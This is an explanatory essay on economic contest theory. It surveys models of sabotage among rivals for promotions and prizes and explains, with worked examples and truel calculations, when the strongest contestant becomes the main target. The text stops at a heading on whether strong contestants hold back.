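# Why strong contestants attract sabotage and may hold back in response

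## What is a contest with sabotage, and who is the strong contestant?

Colleagues who compete for one promotion are in what economists call a contest. Each puts in effort that can't be recovered, and the job goes to whoever performs best relative to the others. A colleague can improve her chances by working harder or by making the others do worse, for instance by keeping a useful file to herself or deliberately not telling them the date of a meeting. Economists call the second route sabotage, and they have developed a fairly small theory of it since the 1980s. In this theory, the strongest competitor should attract the most sabotage, because rivals gain most by damaging whoever is most likely to beat them. A strong competitor who expects this may work less, avoid taking the lead, stay out of the contest or hide their ability.

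*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, describes a real example from Microsoft under its chief executive Steve Ballmer. Managers ranked employees against one another. Those at the top received bonuses and promotions, while those at the bottom often had to fear for their jobs. One engineer reported that people openly sabotaged each other's work and also withheld information so that colleagues would not get ahead of them in the ranking. This is one person's account, so it illustrates how ranking can lead to sabotage but doesn't measure how often it does.

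A contest is a situation in which competitors spend resources they cannot get back to try to win a prize that depends on relative performance. An employee who is passed over for promotion cannot recover the weekends she worked, and the losing side in a lawsuit still has to pay its lawyers. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) lists elections, litigation, patent races and sport among the standard examples, and its definition covers groups as well as individuals. Because only relative performance counts, a contestant gains as much from taking ten points off every rival's score as from adding ten points to its own.

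The workplace version of the theory began with Lazear and Rosen (1981), who studied firms that pay people by rank instead of by output in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. They showed that, for workers who do not mind risk, pay by rank can be as efficient as pay by output. In the models of that period, contestants chose only how hard to work. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Dye (1984), in *The Trouble with Tournaments*, and Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, with first adding destructive behaviour, though Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, finds the incentive for it already mentioned in tournament literature from 1983. Later work builds on Lazear's 1989 article.

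### What counts as sabotage

Effort is whatever a contestant spends to raise its own performance, whether or not it is useful to anyone else, so a lobbyist's hours count as much as an engineer's. Sabotage is a deliberate, costly act that lowers a rival's performance for the saboteur's own gain. Lazear's wider definition, quoted by Chowdhury and Gürtler, is "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of another". Read literally, that includes breaking the office printer in a bad temper. The narrower definition excludes such acts by requiring a motive of gain, which is the main thing that distinguishes sabotage from similar behavior.

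A saboteur harms a rival to get a better chance at the prize, whereas a spiteful person harms someone for the satisfaction. People who punish are responding to a broken norm or an unfair act, often with no material gain to themselves. Cheaters illegally distort their own performance, for example by doping, while saboteurs lower someone else's, which can be legal, as negative campaigning usually is.

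In practice, sabotage can overlap with cheating or look like punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite the claim that the boxer Sonny Liston fought Muhammad Ali with an eye irritant on his gloves, which would have been both cheating and sabotage. They also class the house arrest of the Burmese opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi as sabotage of a political rival, though it could pass for punishment because a powerful actor can bend the norms in its own favour.

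### The payoff, and when sabotage pays

Suppose there is one prize for the winner and the same smaller prize for everybody else. In a promotion race the winner's prize is the better job and the losing prize is the old one. The gap between the two is the prize spread. In slightly simplified notation, Chowdhury and Gürtler write the payoff that contestant i can expect as

πᵢ = w + pᵢ(e, s) · Δw − cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

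The losing prize, w, is the least any contestant gets, and Δw is the prize spread. The term pᵢ is i's chance of winning, which depends on everybody's effort, e, and everybody's sabotage, s. It rises with i's own effort and sabotage and falls with the rivals' effort and the damage they do to i. The last term, cᵢ, is the cost of i's own effort and sabotage. For sabotage, this includes the work of carrying it out and hiding it, and the penalty i risks if caught. Winners and losers both bear this cost because it isn't multiplied by the chance of winning.

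In an invented example, three colleagues each earn 60,000 a year and compete for a promotion that pays 80,000, so the spread is 20,000. One of them has a one-in-three chance of winning. For her, the extra work she does is equivalent to losing 3,000, and the effort of obstructing the others is equivalent to losing 500. Her expected payoff is 60,000 plus a third of 20,000, minus 3,500, which is about 63,200.

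Now she considers one more afternoon of obstruction. If it would lift her chance from 33 to 35 per cent, it is worth two hundredths of 20,000, or 400, and she gains by going ahead as long as the afternoon costs her less than that. A further afternoon might add only one percentage point, worth 200. She should continue until the last unit of sabotage brings in exactly what it costs:

(∂pᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ) · Δw = ∂cᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ

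The left side is the prize spread times the increase in i's chance of winning from the last unit of sabotage against rival j. The right side is the cost of that unit. If even the first unit costs more than the gain it produces, i does not sabotage j.

Sabotage is therefore more attractive when the prize spread is wider, when sabotage is less burdensome for the saboteur, or when the outcome reacts more sharply to damage. Lazear concluded that some narrowing of pay gaps is efficient in firms that reward staff by comparison, because it reduces uncooperative behaviour. But a smaller spread also weakens the reason to work, so total output may rise or fall, as Amegashie (2013) points out in the overview *Sabotage in Contests*. According to *Sabotage* (2024), a textbook chapter, contests that respond strongly to effort may also create a strong incentive for sabotage, so an organiser may have to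 balance rewarding merit against limiting damage.

A contestant who works harder improves her position against everyone at once, but to sabotage she has to pick a victim, and this difference matters a great deal for the strong. With three rivals she makes four decisions, one about effort and three about sabotage, and the rule above applies to each rival separately. If all rivals are equally easy to damage, she directs her first hour of sabotage at the rival where it most increases her own chance of winning.

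### Who is strong

"Strong" has two meanings in this research. The first is that a contestant is able from the start and so produces more with the same effort. Münster gives each contestant a number for how hard they find productive work, with a lower number meaning greater ability. Chowdhury and Gürtler get much the same effect by assuming that an able contestant values the prize more. Münster represents talent for sabotage with a separate number, so a mediocre worker who is good at sabotage is not a strong contestant in this sense, even though he may well win the promotion.

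The other meaning of "strong" is being ahead partway through the contest. Three colleagues may start the year with identical abilities, and by June one of them has the best sales figures, whether through hard work or luck. Both kinds of contestant are called favourites, but they have different options. A contestant can avoid building a lead by easing off in the first half. This would not reduce their ability, though they may be able to hide it.

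In either sense, strength can attract sabotage only if rivals see it. Münster assumes that contestants know one another's abilities, reasoning that people who work side by side usually do, while their superiors know considerably less. That is plausible for an office, but among strangers the only clue to who is strong may be the interim standings, meaning whatever contestants can see of one another's performance before the end.

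### How sabotage does its damage

Much also depends on how sabotage reduces the victim's output. In Münster's model the damage is additive, so a contestant's output equals what its effort produces, minus the damage its rivals inflict, plus or minus luck. This damage does not depend on how hard the victim has worked. Proportional damage instead removes a share of the output.

If one colleague has produced 100 units and another 60, additive damage of 20 units leaves them with 80 and 40, while proportional damage of 20 per cent leaves them with 80 and 48. The first colleague ends up with 80 either way, but her incentive to keep working differs because her next unit counts in full under additive damage and as only 0.8 of a unit under proportional damage.

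Shredding twenty finished reports is additive damage. Proportional damage slows all of a victim's work, as some office sabotage does. Amegashie repeats a story from John Dvorak, an editor at PC Magazine, about a friend who won a promotion after breaking into the office messaging system, tampering with the workgroup software and manipulating the appointment calendars. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (2024) models a tournament with proportional damage. Amegashie also lists variants from the literature in which sabotage makes the prize less valuable to the victim or raises the victim's cost per unit of output. A higher unit cost resembles proportional damage because both make each further unit of output more expensive to produce.

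Contestants in these models act before seeing who attacks them, knowing that others can sabotage. Economists predict their behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing only its own. In an interior equilibrium, every contestant works and sabotages every rival at least a little. The alternative is a lopsided outcome in which, for example, the other contestants sabotage only the favourite.

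Most models assume an interior equilibrium because the general case is hard to solve. Münster does so for his main results, then shows in a worked example that no such equilibrium exists when contestants differ too much in ability. Results that rely on this assumption are therefore a poor guide to contests in which one contestant is much stronger than the rest.

### Two claims that need separate tests

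These definitions make the two ideas about strong contestants testable. The first is that the strongest contestant is the main target of sabotage. With three or more contestants, this means that rivals sabotage the strongest more than they sabotage anyone else. With only two, each has just one possible target, so it means that the weaker contestant sabotages the stronger more than the stronger sabotages the weaker.

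The second claim is that the strong contestant holds back as a result. Holding back means working less than one would if sabotage were impossible, so the claim compares the equilibrium with sabotage to the one without it. Holding back is different from staying out of the contest. It is also different from concealment, since a contestant can hide its ability or results and still work at full effort.

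Contestants can attract more sabotage without working less, as Münster's model with additive damage shows. In its interior equilibrium, abler contestants suffer more sabotage, but the damage does not appear in the condition that determines how hard they work. The shredded reports are lost whatever the victim does, and the next report is worth as much as before. The ablest contestants may still refuse to enter, because the extra sabotage can leave them worse off than weaker colleagues.

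Contestants can also stop increasing their productive effort when none of them is stronger than the others. Amegashie describes his own two-stage model in which all contestants are identical. Up to a certain prize size, they respond to a bigger prize with more productive effort and do not sabotage. Beyond that size, productive effort stays flat and only sabotage grows.

An experiment in which people work less hard under the threat of sabotage is weak support for the claim that strong contestants hold back in response to it. To support that claim well, the experiment would have to show that the strong contestants cut their effort, and that they did so because they expected to be the target. A favourite with a comfortable lead may ease off simply because they no longer need to work so hard.

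## Why do rivals aim at the strongest contestant?

The idea that strength makes someone a target predates the economics of sabotage. Game theorist Martin Shubik's 1954 essay *Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?* describes a duel between three people of unequal skill. The best shot may be the least likely to survive, because both opponents fire at the best shot first. The duel shows the choice of victim in its simplest form, although it is not a contest with sabotage because nobody in it works or produces anything.

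### The three-way duel

*Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* (Archetti, 2011) analyzes a version of the duel in which A, B and C hit their targets with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and all three know these probabilities. Before each shot, a random draw picks the shooter from those still in the duel. Anyone hit is out, and the last one left wins.

When only two people are left, each person's chance of winning is their own hit rate divided by the sum of the two hit rates, because misses only prolong the duel and the first hit decides it. A beats C with a chance of 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent, B beats C with a chance of 0.6/1.0, or 60 per cent, and A beats B with a chance of 0.8/1.4, or 57 per cent.

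When three people are left, the shooter is equally likely to hit either opponent, so the choice of target only determines whom the shooter would face after a hit. Everybody would rather face the weaker opponent. C would win 40 per cent of duels against B but only 33 per cent against A, so C aims at A. B also aims at A, because B would rather face C. A aims at B for the same reason, so nobody aims at C.

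In the first round, each of the three has a one-in-three chance of getting the shot. A drops out if B or C gets the shot and hits, a chance of (0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 33 per cent. B drops out with a chance of 0.8/3, or 27 per cent. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases the shot misses and the round starts again. If we ignore the misses, A is the first to fall in five cases out of nine and B in four out of nine, while C always reaches the final duel. A has a 2/3 chance of beating C in that duel, so A wins overall with a chance of 4/9 × 2/3, or 30 per cent. B wins 33 per cent of the time and C 37 per cent, so their chances of winning are in the reverse order of their accuracy.

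Deliberate aiming causes this reversal. Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* shows that if all three picked their targets at random, their chances of winning would be proportional to their hit rates, giving A 44 per cent, B 33 and C 22. B does equally well either way, so the 15 percentage points that A loses under deliberate aiming all go to C.

The three don't need to agree on anything for this to happen. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* lists the winning chances for every combination of targets when A, B and C have hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose A and B start by aiming at C, while C aims at B. C can raise its chance of winning from 7.2 to 8.5 per cent by switching to A. B then gains by switching to A as well, from 48.1 to 54.1 per cent. A can now raise its own chance from 24.2 to 29.0 per cent by switching from C to B. This is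 the only combination in which nobody can gain by changing target alone. A's switch also raises C's chance from 21.8 to 36.2 per cent, but A can't prevent that without lowering its own.

The weakest shot does not always have the best chance of surviving. If A's hit rate is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, Archetti's formulas make C the most likely survivor only if C's hit rate is above about 0.35. If A's rate stayed at 0.8 but B's were 0.4 and C's 0.2, A would win 46 per cent of the time, more than either opponent, though random aiming would have given A 57 per cent. Toral and Amengual also studied a large population of shooters in which every hit rate from 0 to 1 was equally common. When random groups of three from this population fight such duels, the best shots still win most often. In general, the others aim at the best shot, which lowers the best shot's chances by an amount that depends on how good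 the others are. Additional players lower those chances further because they also aim at the best shot. In Amengual and Toral's simulations with four players, the first to be eliminated were mostly the good shots.

Missing on purpose never helps when the shooter is drawn at random, but it may help C if the three shoot in a fixed order from worst to best. A and B then shoot at each other, and C has the first shot at whoever survives. With the hit rates 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, a calculation from these rules gives C about a 50 per cent chance of winning by missing on purpose, compared with about 38 per cent by firing at A.

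The duel differs from office politics in several ways. In the duel, shooting takes no effort, and one hit removes the victim completely. A is also dangerous because A is good at destroying others, whereas the colleague most likely to win a promotion may have no talent for sabotage. To apply the argument to sabotage, one has to show that high output alone is enough to make someone the target.

### Why damage to the likelier winner is worth more

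Münster shows this for a tournament with at least three contestants. The contestants know one another's costs and all choose at the same time. Whoever has the highest output gets the prize and the others get nothing. Damage is additive, and in the simplest version of the model, in which every unit of effort and sabotage has the same effect, output is

qᵢ = xᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is contestant i's effort, sⱼᵢ is the sabotage that rival j directs at i, and εᵢ is luck. The sum runs over all of i's rivals. Each contestant's luck is drawn independently from the same distribution.

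Suppose C is deciding whether to destroy a unit of A's output or a unit of B's, and A is more likely to win than B. C gets the prize only by beating both. For any given amount of luck on C's side, C's chance of winning is therefore the chance of beating A multiplied by the chance of beating B. If these are 0.4 and 0.8, C's chance of winning is 0.32. Adding 0.05 to the chance of beating A raises it to 0.45 × 0.8, or 0.36, while adding 0.05 to the chance of beating B raises it to 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.34. The first gain is twice as large because C usually beats B anyway, so A is usually the one who keeps C from winning.

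A unit of damage need not improve both chances by the same 0.05, though. If A is far ahead, C will seldom finish close enough for one unit to change the result between them, so the unit might help C more against B. Münster rules this out by assuming that the distribution of luck is log-concave, as the normal distribution and most others in common use are. Under this assumption, the further ahead a rival is, the larger the proportion by which a unit of damage raises one's chance of beating that rival. It follows that destroying a unit of one rival's output gains more than destroying a unit of another's exactly when the first rival is more likely to win (Münster's Lemma 1).

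In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler reach the same conclusion more directly for an extreme case, in which a contestant is sure that one rival is able enough to beat all the others. The contestant can then win only by beating that rival, so sabotaging anyone else is pointless. They also mention a related result by Beviá and Corchón (2006), who studied contestants that share what they jointly produce. In that setting, someone unwilling to sabotage a rival of a given ability will not sabotage any less able rival either.

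Whom a contestant sabotages depends on the cost of sabotage as well as the value of the damage. Münster assumes that sabotaging one rival costs a contestant the same as sabotaging another, and that each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. Suppose C sabotaged B more than A, even though A had the higher expected output. The last unit of damage to B would cost C at least as much as one more unit of damage to A, and would benefit C less. C could therefore do better by shifting some sabotage from B to A. So in any equilibrium, if A's expected output is higher than B's, every other contestant sabotages A at least as much as B, and strictly more unless they leave both alone (Proposition 1).

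Expected output here means a contestant's average output across good and bad luck, after everyone's sabotage. The proposition compares only how third parties treat A and B, so it needs at least three contestants. The result also depends on the form of the damage. In a tournament model by Chen (2003), where the harm from one more act of sabotage depends on how much the victim has already suffered, the contestant with the highest expected output does not always attract the most sabotage.

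In Münster's model, sabotage by third parties can narrow a lead but not reverse it. Suppose A is ahead of B when we count only their own work and their sabotage of each other. The other contestants then destroy at least as much of A's output as of B's, but not enough to push A's expected output below B's. This differs from the duel, where A can end up with the worst chances of all. A likely reason is that a shot either removes its victim or does nothing, while sabotage can be done in small amounts. As A's expected output approaches B's, the extra gain from attacking A rather than B disappears, so the others have no reason to push A lower.

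Sabotage doesn't always make contestants' chances more equal. Münster gives the case of contestants who are equally productive but very unequal as saboteurs. Their chances would be equal without sabotage, and the ability to sabotage could make them unequal.

### When everyone ends up with the same chance

The favourite's advantage disappears entirely under slightly stricter conditions. Münster's Proposition 2 assumes that every unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, and that a saboteur's cost depends only on the total amount of sabotage, not on how it is divided among rivals. In an interior equilibrium, each of n contestants then has a 1/n chance of winning, however much they differ in ability.

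C will sabotage both A and B only if they have equal chances of winning. If A had a better chance than B, C could move a little sabotage from B to A. C's costs would stay the same and, by Lemma 1, C's chance would go up, so the original choice wasn't C's best. The same reasoning applies to A and B, so if all three sabotage both their rivals, all three chances must be equal. The chances must also be equal if, for example, only two of the contestants sabotage both their rivals.

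If everybody's expected output is the same, Proposition 1 no longer identifies who suffers most. Münster's Proposition 3 covers this case for contestants whose costs of work and of sabotage are separate. More able contestants still work harder, since an extra unit of output is worth the same to everyone and is easier for them to produce. They can end up level with the others only if rivals destroy more of their output. So contestants with greater productive ability suffer more sabotage, regardless of how good they are at sabotage themselves. This extra sabotage offsets their extra output, so the final results no longer show who the strong contestants are.

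### A worked example

The figures below are calculated from Münster's Example 1, with invented values for the prize and the luck. In that example, a contestant's cost is half their cost factor, multiplied by the sum of their effort squared and their total sabotage squared. A and B are able and have a cost factor of 1, while C is weaker and has a cost factor of 2. The winner gets 600 and the losers get nothing. Luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 14.1.

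When all chances are equal, one more unit of output raises a contestant's chance of winning by two percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 600, or 12. For A and B, the cost of another unit of effort equals the number of units they already put in, so they stop at 12. At any level of effort, another unit costs C twice as much, so C stops at 6.

One unit of damage to a single rival is worth 6, half as much as a unit of output, because it improves the saboteur's position against only one of two rivals. A and B therefore each do 6 units of sabotage and C does 3, for a total of 15 units of damage. Since A and B each produce 6 units more than C, each must suffer 6 more units of damage than C for all three to finish level. The only way to divide the 15 units is then 7 for A, 7 for B and 1 for C.

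| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost factor | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Effort | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Sabotage carried out | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Damage suffered | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Expected output | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance × prize | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of effort and sabotage | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Expected payoff | 110 | 110 | 155 |

C works half as hard as the others, has the same chance of promotion and ends up with a payoff 45 higher than theirs. With the same prize, costs and luck but no possibility of sabotage, C would win about 19 per cent of the time and have a payoff of about 93. A and B would each win about 40 per cent of the time and have a payoff of about 163. The possibility of sabotage therefore makes C better off and both able contestants worse off.

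Most of the damage to A and B comes from each other. If A and B behave alike, each aims 5.5 of their 6 units at the other and 0.5 at C, while C divides 3 units evenly between them. Other divisions are possible, because Münster's equilibrium fixes only the total sabotage each contestant carries out and suffers. But in all of them, A and B each aim at least 5 of their 6 units at the other.

### When the gap in ability is too large

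In this example, sabotage fully equalises the contestants' chances only up to a cost factor of 2.5 for C. At 2.5, C's effort is down to 4.8 units and the three contestants carry out 14.4 units of sabotage in total. A and B each produce 7.2 units more than C, so levelling the outputs takes 7.2 units of sabotage against each of them, which leaves none for C. If C is weaker still, equal chances would require negative sabotage against C, meaning that somebody would have to help C, which nobody has a reason to do.

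Past that point all the sabotage goes to A and B, and C still falls behind. If C's cost factor were 4, equalising the chances would take 18 units of damage to A and B combined, but the contestants would want to do only 13.5. In the resulting unequal equilibrium, C has about a 29 per cent chance of winning, and A and B have about 35 per cent each. Without sabotage C's chance would be about 15 per cent, so sabotage still closes most of the gap between C and the others.

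The limit is lower when one strong contestant faces two weaker ones. The equalisation is then complete only if the weaker contestants' cost factor is at most 1.6. At 1.6 they already aim all their sabotage at the favourite, so they have no more to shift if their costs are higher. Above that limit, the favourite, who has no other rivals, still sabotages them and is the most likely to win despite being their only target.

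Münster concludes that lopsided equilibria are more likely when there are many contestants. This follows from his formula if at least two of them are able. With exactly two able contestants, the limit drops from 2.5 for three contestants to about 1.6 for ten. With only one, the formula gives the opposite result, and the limit rises from 1.6 for three contestants to almost 2 for ten. More weak rivals can together do more damage to one favourite, even if each does little.

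A larger field also weakens the motive to sabotage anyone, because everyone except the victim benefits from the damage. Suppose A, B and C have winning chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and C does a small amount of damage to A. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, which keeps the calculation simple, B gains 60 per cent of the winning chance that A loses and C gains only 40 per cent, although C made all the effort. With more bystanders, C's share would be smaller. If even the first unit of sabotage takes substantial effort, the contestants may leave the favourite alone.

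### How far the argument reaches

Strong contestants can also attract sabotage in knockout tournaments, even though each contestant has only one opponent at a time. Münster points out that semi-finalists care about whom they will meet in the final, so they have a reason to sabotage the stronger contestant in the other semi-final or help the weaker one. People in the three-way duel reason the same way when they choose their target based on whom they would rather face next.

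Münster also uses the model to explain why, in some psychological studies, victims of workplace bullying were more achievement-oriented, punctual and accurate than other staff. Researchers often attribute this to group norms, which a very diligent colleague may violate. Münster argues that diligent colleagues are more dangerous rivals for promotion. Both explanations fit the finding, so it supports the model only weakly.

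Lazear argued that firms could limit sabotage by keeping competitors for a promotion apart, which makes sabotage harder. Münster adds that people who rarely work together are also less likely to know who their most dangerous rival is. Any remaining sabotage is then less likely to target the ablest person, so the firm is more likely to promote that person.

The choice of target also depends on the prizes. In Münster's model only the winner gets anything, so a contestant gains nothing by coming second instead of last. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) analyses three contestants who may receive different prizes for first, second and third place. As in Münster's model, when there is a prize only for first place, contestants do best to sabotage the stronger of their two opponents, and this often equalises the chances of winning. If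 the second prize is large enough, sabotage can shift to the weaker opponent.

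## When is someone other than the strongest the target?

A large second prize can shift sabotage to the weaker rival because it rewards contestants for merely avoiding last place. Take C again, who beats A with a chance of 0.4 and B with a chance of 0.8, and suppose that first and second place earn the same prize while last place earns nothing. C comes last only by losing to both, a chance of 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 per cent. Sabotage that adds 0.05 to C's chance of beating A cuts this to 11 per cent, while the same gain against B cuts it to 9 per cent. C should therefore sabotage B. Huang and colleagues conclude that an organiser can use several prizes to draw sabotage away from the best performers and so select them more reliably.

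Even with a single prize, contestants may sabotage someone other than the strongest if some rivals are easier to damage than others, if another round follows, or if contestants compete in teams.

### When some rivals are easier to damage

Unlike Münster, Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, assumed that each further attack on a victim does less damage than the one before. Suppose, with invented figures, that the damage is ten times the square root of the total attack, and that others have already attacked A with 16 units and B with 4. C's next unit would destroy about 1.2 units of A's output or 2.4 units of B's. C therefore does better to attack B, even though A is the more dangerous rival, unless C gains about twice as much from each unit of output A loses as from each unit B loses.

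Contestants in Chen's model also differ in their talent for sabotage. As Münster explains, the total attack on a contestant depends on relative ability, meaning how good someone is at productive work compared with sabotage. Someone twice as productive as a colleague but three times as good at sabotage would be attacked less than the colleague.

A contestant gains exactly as much from raising her own output by a unit as from lowering every rival's output by a unit. Both take the same kind of effort in Chen's model, so if everyone does some of each, the two must take the same amount of effort. For a good worker who is a poor saboteur, that is true only if her rivals have suffered little sabotage so far and are still easy to damage. Her rivals are everyone except her, so they can have suffered less than any other contestant's rivals only if she has suffered the most.

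If all contestants are equally good at sabotage, ranking them by relative ability gives the same order as ranking them by productive ability, and Chen and Münster agree on who is sabotaged most. Chen also finds that abler people generally attract more attacks. The exception matters for contestants who are good at their work and even better at sabotage.

Münster considers another exception, which he calls easy victims: contestants who lose more output than others from the same act of sabotage. New employees are an example, because they depend on colleagues for information about the job and the firm. Suppose destroying a unit of A's output is worth 12 to C and destroying a unit of B's is worth 8. If an hour of sabotage destroys one unit of A's output but two units of B's, the hour is worth 12 against A and 16 against B, so C attacks B, although A is more likely to win.

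As B falls behind, C gains less from destroying B's output, and stops favouring B as a target once an hour of sabotage is worth the same against A or B. By then B is less likely to win than A. In an interior equilibrium, the contestants' chances of winning therefore depend only on how well they withstand sabotage, so the one who is hardest to damage has the best chance, however productive the others are. Münster connects this with psychological studies in which victims of workplace bullying were less assertive and worse at handling conflict than other staff. In his model, people can become victims because they are dangerous rivals or because they are easy to harm, so a bullied employee is not necessarily a strong one.

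### When there is another round to come

In a contest with several rounds, a contestant can benefit from removing a weak rival early. Gürtler and Münster (2009), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, analysed three contestants who compete over two rounds and can each push one rival back a step per round. Two start level, and the third, the underdog, starts one step behind.

If those gaps remain after the first round, the underdog is in the best position. The two leaders attack each other in the final round and the underdog attacks one of them, which leaves the underdog with a 50 per cent chance of winning and each leader with 25 per cent. But if the underdog is two or more steps behind by then, only the leaders can win, and each has a 50 per cent chance. With a prize of 100, pushing the underdog out of reach raises each leader's expected winnings by 25. The leaders attack the underdog in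 the first round because they expect to be targets in the final round.

One successful attack is enough, so each leader would prefer the other to carry it out. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster describe, each leader therefore attacks with some probability rather than always. If an attack costs 4, their formulas imply that each leader attacks the underdog about 93 per cent of the time, while the underdog attacks each leader about 7 per cent of the time. The game has other equilibria, so leaders need not behave this way.

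Knockout tournaments give the strongest contestant a reason to sabotage others. In *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005), four contestants play two semi-finals and a final, and whoever puts in more effort wins each match. Before the semi-finals, each can help the weaker contestant in the other semi-final, which Amegashie and Runkel count as indirect sabotage of the stronger one. They leave out sabotage of current opponents.

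Suppose the four contestants value winning at 100, 80, 60 and 40, with higher values representing greater ability. In this kind of final, the stronger finalist can expect to gain the difference between the two values, and the weaker one almost nothing. The strongest contestant therefore expects to gain 20 from a final against the second-best but 60 from a final against the weakest. If the strongest meets the third-best in one semi-final and the second-best meets the weakest in the other, the strongest spends 5 on helping the weakest by sabotaging the second-best. Nobody else sabotages anyone. The weakest then has about a 71 per cent chance of beating the second-best, who would almost certainly have won without the sabotage.

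The plan also makes the third-best contestant fight harder to reach the final, because it too now has a good chance of an easy one. The strongest therefore reaches the final only about 85 per cent of the time instead of almost always, but its expected payoff still rises from 20 to about 29 after paying for the help.

The result depends on the draw. If the two strongest contestants meet in the same semi-final, nobody sabotages. Helping the weakest contestant reach the final would make the final more attractive to both the strongest and the second-best, so the strongest would gain no advantage in their own match. The two weaker contestants expect to gain almost nothing from a final against either of the strong ones, so they don't care which of them gets through.

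Amegashie and Runkel mention a possible real case, Howard Dean, who sought the Democratic nomination for the 2004 US presidential election. Dean was arguably a more dangerous opponent for George W. Bush than the eventual nominee, John Kerry, and media friendly to Bush reported negatively on him during the primaries. They admit that it is hard to say whether Dean lost the nomination because of this coverage or because he lacked support among Democrats.

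### When the contestants are teams

In *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, Gürtler (2005) considered two teams, each with one able and one less able member. The winning team divides the prize equally, and members can sabotage individuals on the other team. In equilibrium, they sabotage only the other team's less able member.

In Gürtler's example, an able team member exerts 5 units of effort and a less able one exerts 2. Team output is the sum of the square roots of the two efforts, plus a constant times the product of the efforts. Taking one unit of effort from the able member lowers the square-root part by 0.24, while taking it from the less able member lowers it by 0.41, because each unit adds less when a member is already exerting more. The product falls from 10 to 8 in the first case and from 10 to 5 in the second, because the lost unit is multiplied by the other member's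 effort. If the constant is 0.1, the team loses about 0.44 units of output when the able member is sabotaged and 0.91 when the less able one is.

Both reasons come from the way team members' work combines. If a team's output were the sum of what its members produced, destroying a unit would do the same harm whoever had produced it, and saboteurs would have no reason to single out the weaker member. Gürtler's result therefore applies better to teams whose members depend on one another than to, say, a sales team whose output is the total of individual sales.

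### When rivals leave the leader alone

Rivals may also attack nobody if the leader is already too far ahead. In the final round of Gürtler and Münster's model, two rivals can push the leader back by at most two steps. A leader who is three steps ahead is therefore certain to win, and sabotage would only waste the rivals' effort. When the lead is two steps, two level rivals can catch the leader only if both attack. If one rival is further behind, that rival can't win and has no reason to help, so the leader is safe.

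This is consistent with Münster's finding that weak rivals may direct all their sabotage at a much stronger favourite. In his model, luck can in principle overturn any lead, so the rivals always have something to gain from reducing it. In Gürtler and Münster's model, contestants move by fixed steps, and a lead beyond a certain size can't be overturned. Real contests lie between the two. A large lead protects the leader when little time is left, but may not earlier on.

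Rivals may not attack even a leader they could catch, because the other challengers share the benefit of any attack. Economists call this a public good, and people tend to provide too little of it. When two rivals are tied two steps behind the leader, Gürtler and Münster find one equilibrium in which both attack the leader and another in which neither does, since an attack by only one of them achieves nothing. This limits how much sabotage occurs, but it doesn't make a weaker rival a better target, because attacking another challenger also helps the remaining contestants, including the leader.

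### When there are only two contestants

With only two contestants, the question is which of them sabotages more. When they compete for the same prize, a unit of damage is worth as much to the favourite as to the underdog, because any rise in one's chance of winning is an equal fall in the other's. The argument that damage to the likelier winner is worth more therefore does not apply. If damage is additive and sabotage costs both the same, they sabotage each other equally. Any difference must come from how much effort and sabotage cost each contestant or how effective each is at them.

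In a model by Deutscher and co-authors (2013), which Chowdhury and Gürtler summarise, less able contestants have more reason to sabotage because they put in less productive effort. Abler contestants put in more effort because they gain more from it. Effort and sabotage are substitutes, meaning that doing more of one makes the other less worthwhile, as when both draw on the same limited time or energy. Deutscher and co-authors tested the idea on German professional football.

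In an invented example, an extra unit of output, or of damage to the opponent, is worth 7.5 to each contestant. The favourite produces 1.2 units of output per unit of effort and the underdog 0.8. The cost of another unit of effort equals the units of effort already made plus half the units of sabotage. The cost of another unit of sabotage equals the units of sabotage already carried out plus half the units of effort. The favourite then does best with 7 units of effort and 4 of sabotage, and the underdog with 3 of effort and 6 of sabotage. If effort did not raise the cost of sabotage, each would carry out 7.5 units of sabotage.

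The stronger contestant suffers more sabotage in this model because the opponent puts less effort into productive work, not because the favourite poses a greater danger. The argument fails if productive effort makes sabotage easier, for example by bringing a contestant closer to the opponent's work, or if the favourite is also much better at sabotage. Amegashie and Runkel mention a two-contestant model by Kräkel (2004) with costless sabotage, which has an equilibrium where only the abler contestant sabotages. Strength alone therefore does not determine which of two contestants suffers more.

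### Conditions and likely targets

| Condition | Likely target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One prize, additive damage, rivals equally easy to damage | The rival most likely to win | Münster |
| A large second prize | The weaker rival | Huang and colleagues |
| Repeated attacks on one victim do less and less damage, and talent for sabotage differs | Whoever is best at productive work relative to sabotage | Chen |
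| Some contestants lose more output from the same act | Easy victims as well as dangerous rivals | Münster |
| Two level leaders, an underdog one step behind, two rounds left | Possibly the underdog, in the first round | Gürtler and Münster |
| Knockout with strongest against third-best and second-best against weakest | The second-best, through help for the weakest | Amegashie and Runkel |
| Teams whose members depend on one another, with diminishing returns to effort | The less able member of the opposing team | Gürtler |
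| Last round, leader out of reach | Nobody | Gürtler and Münster |
| Two contestants, effort and sabotage are substitutes, the abler gets more from effort | Each other, with more damage to the stronger | Deutscher and co-authors |

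## Does the threat of sabotage make a strong contestant work less?

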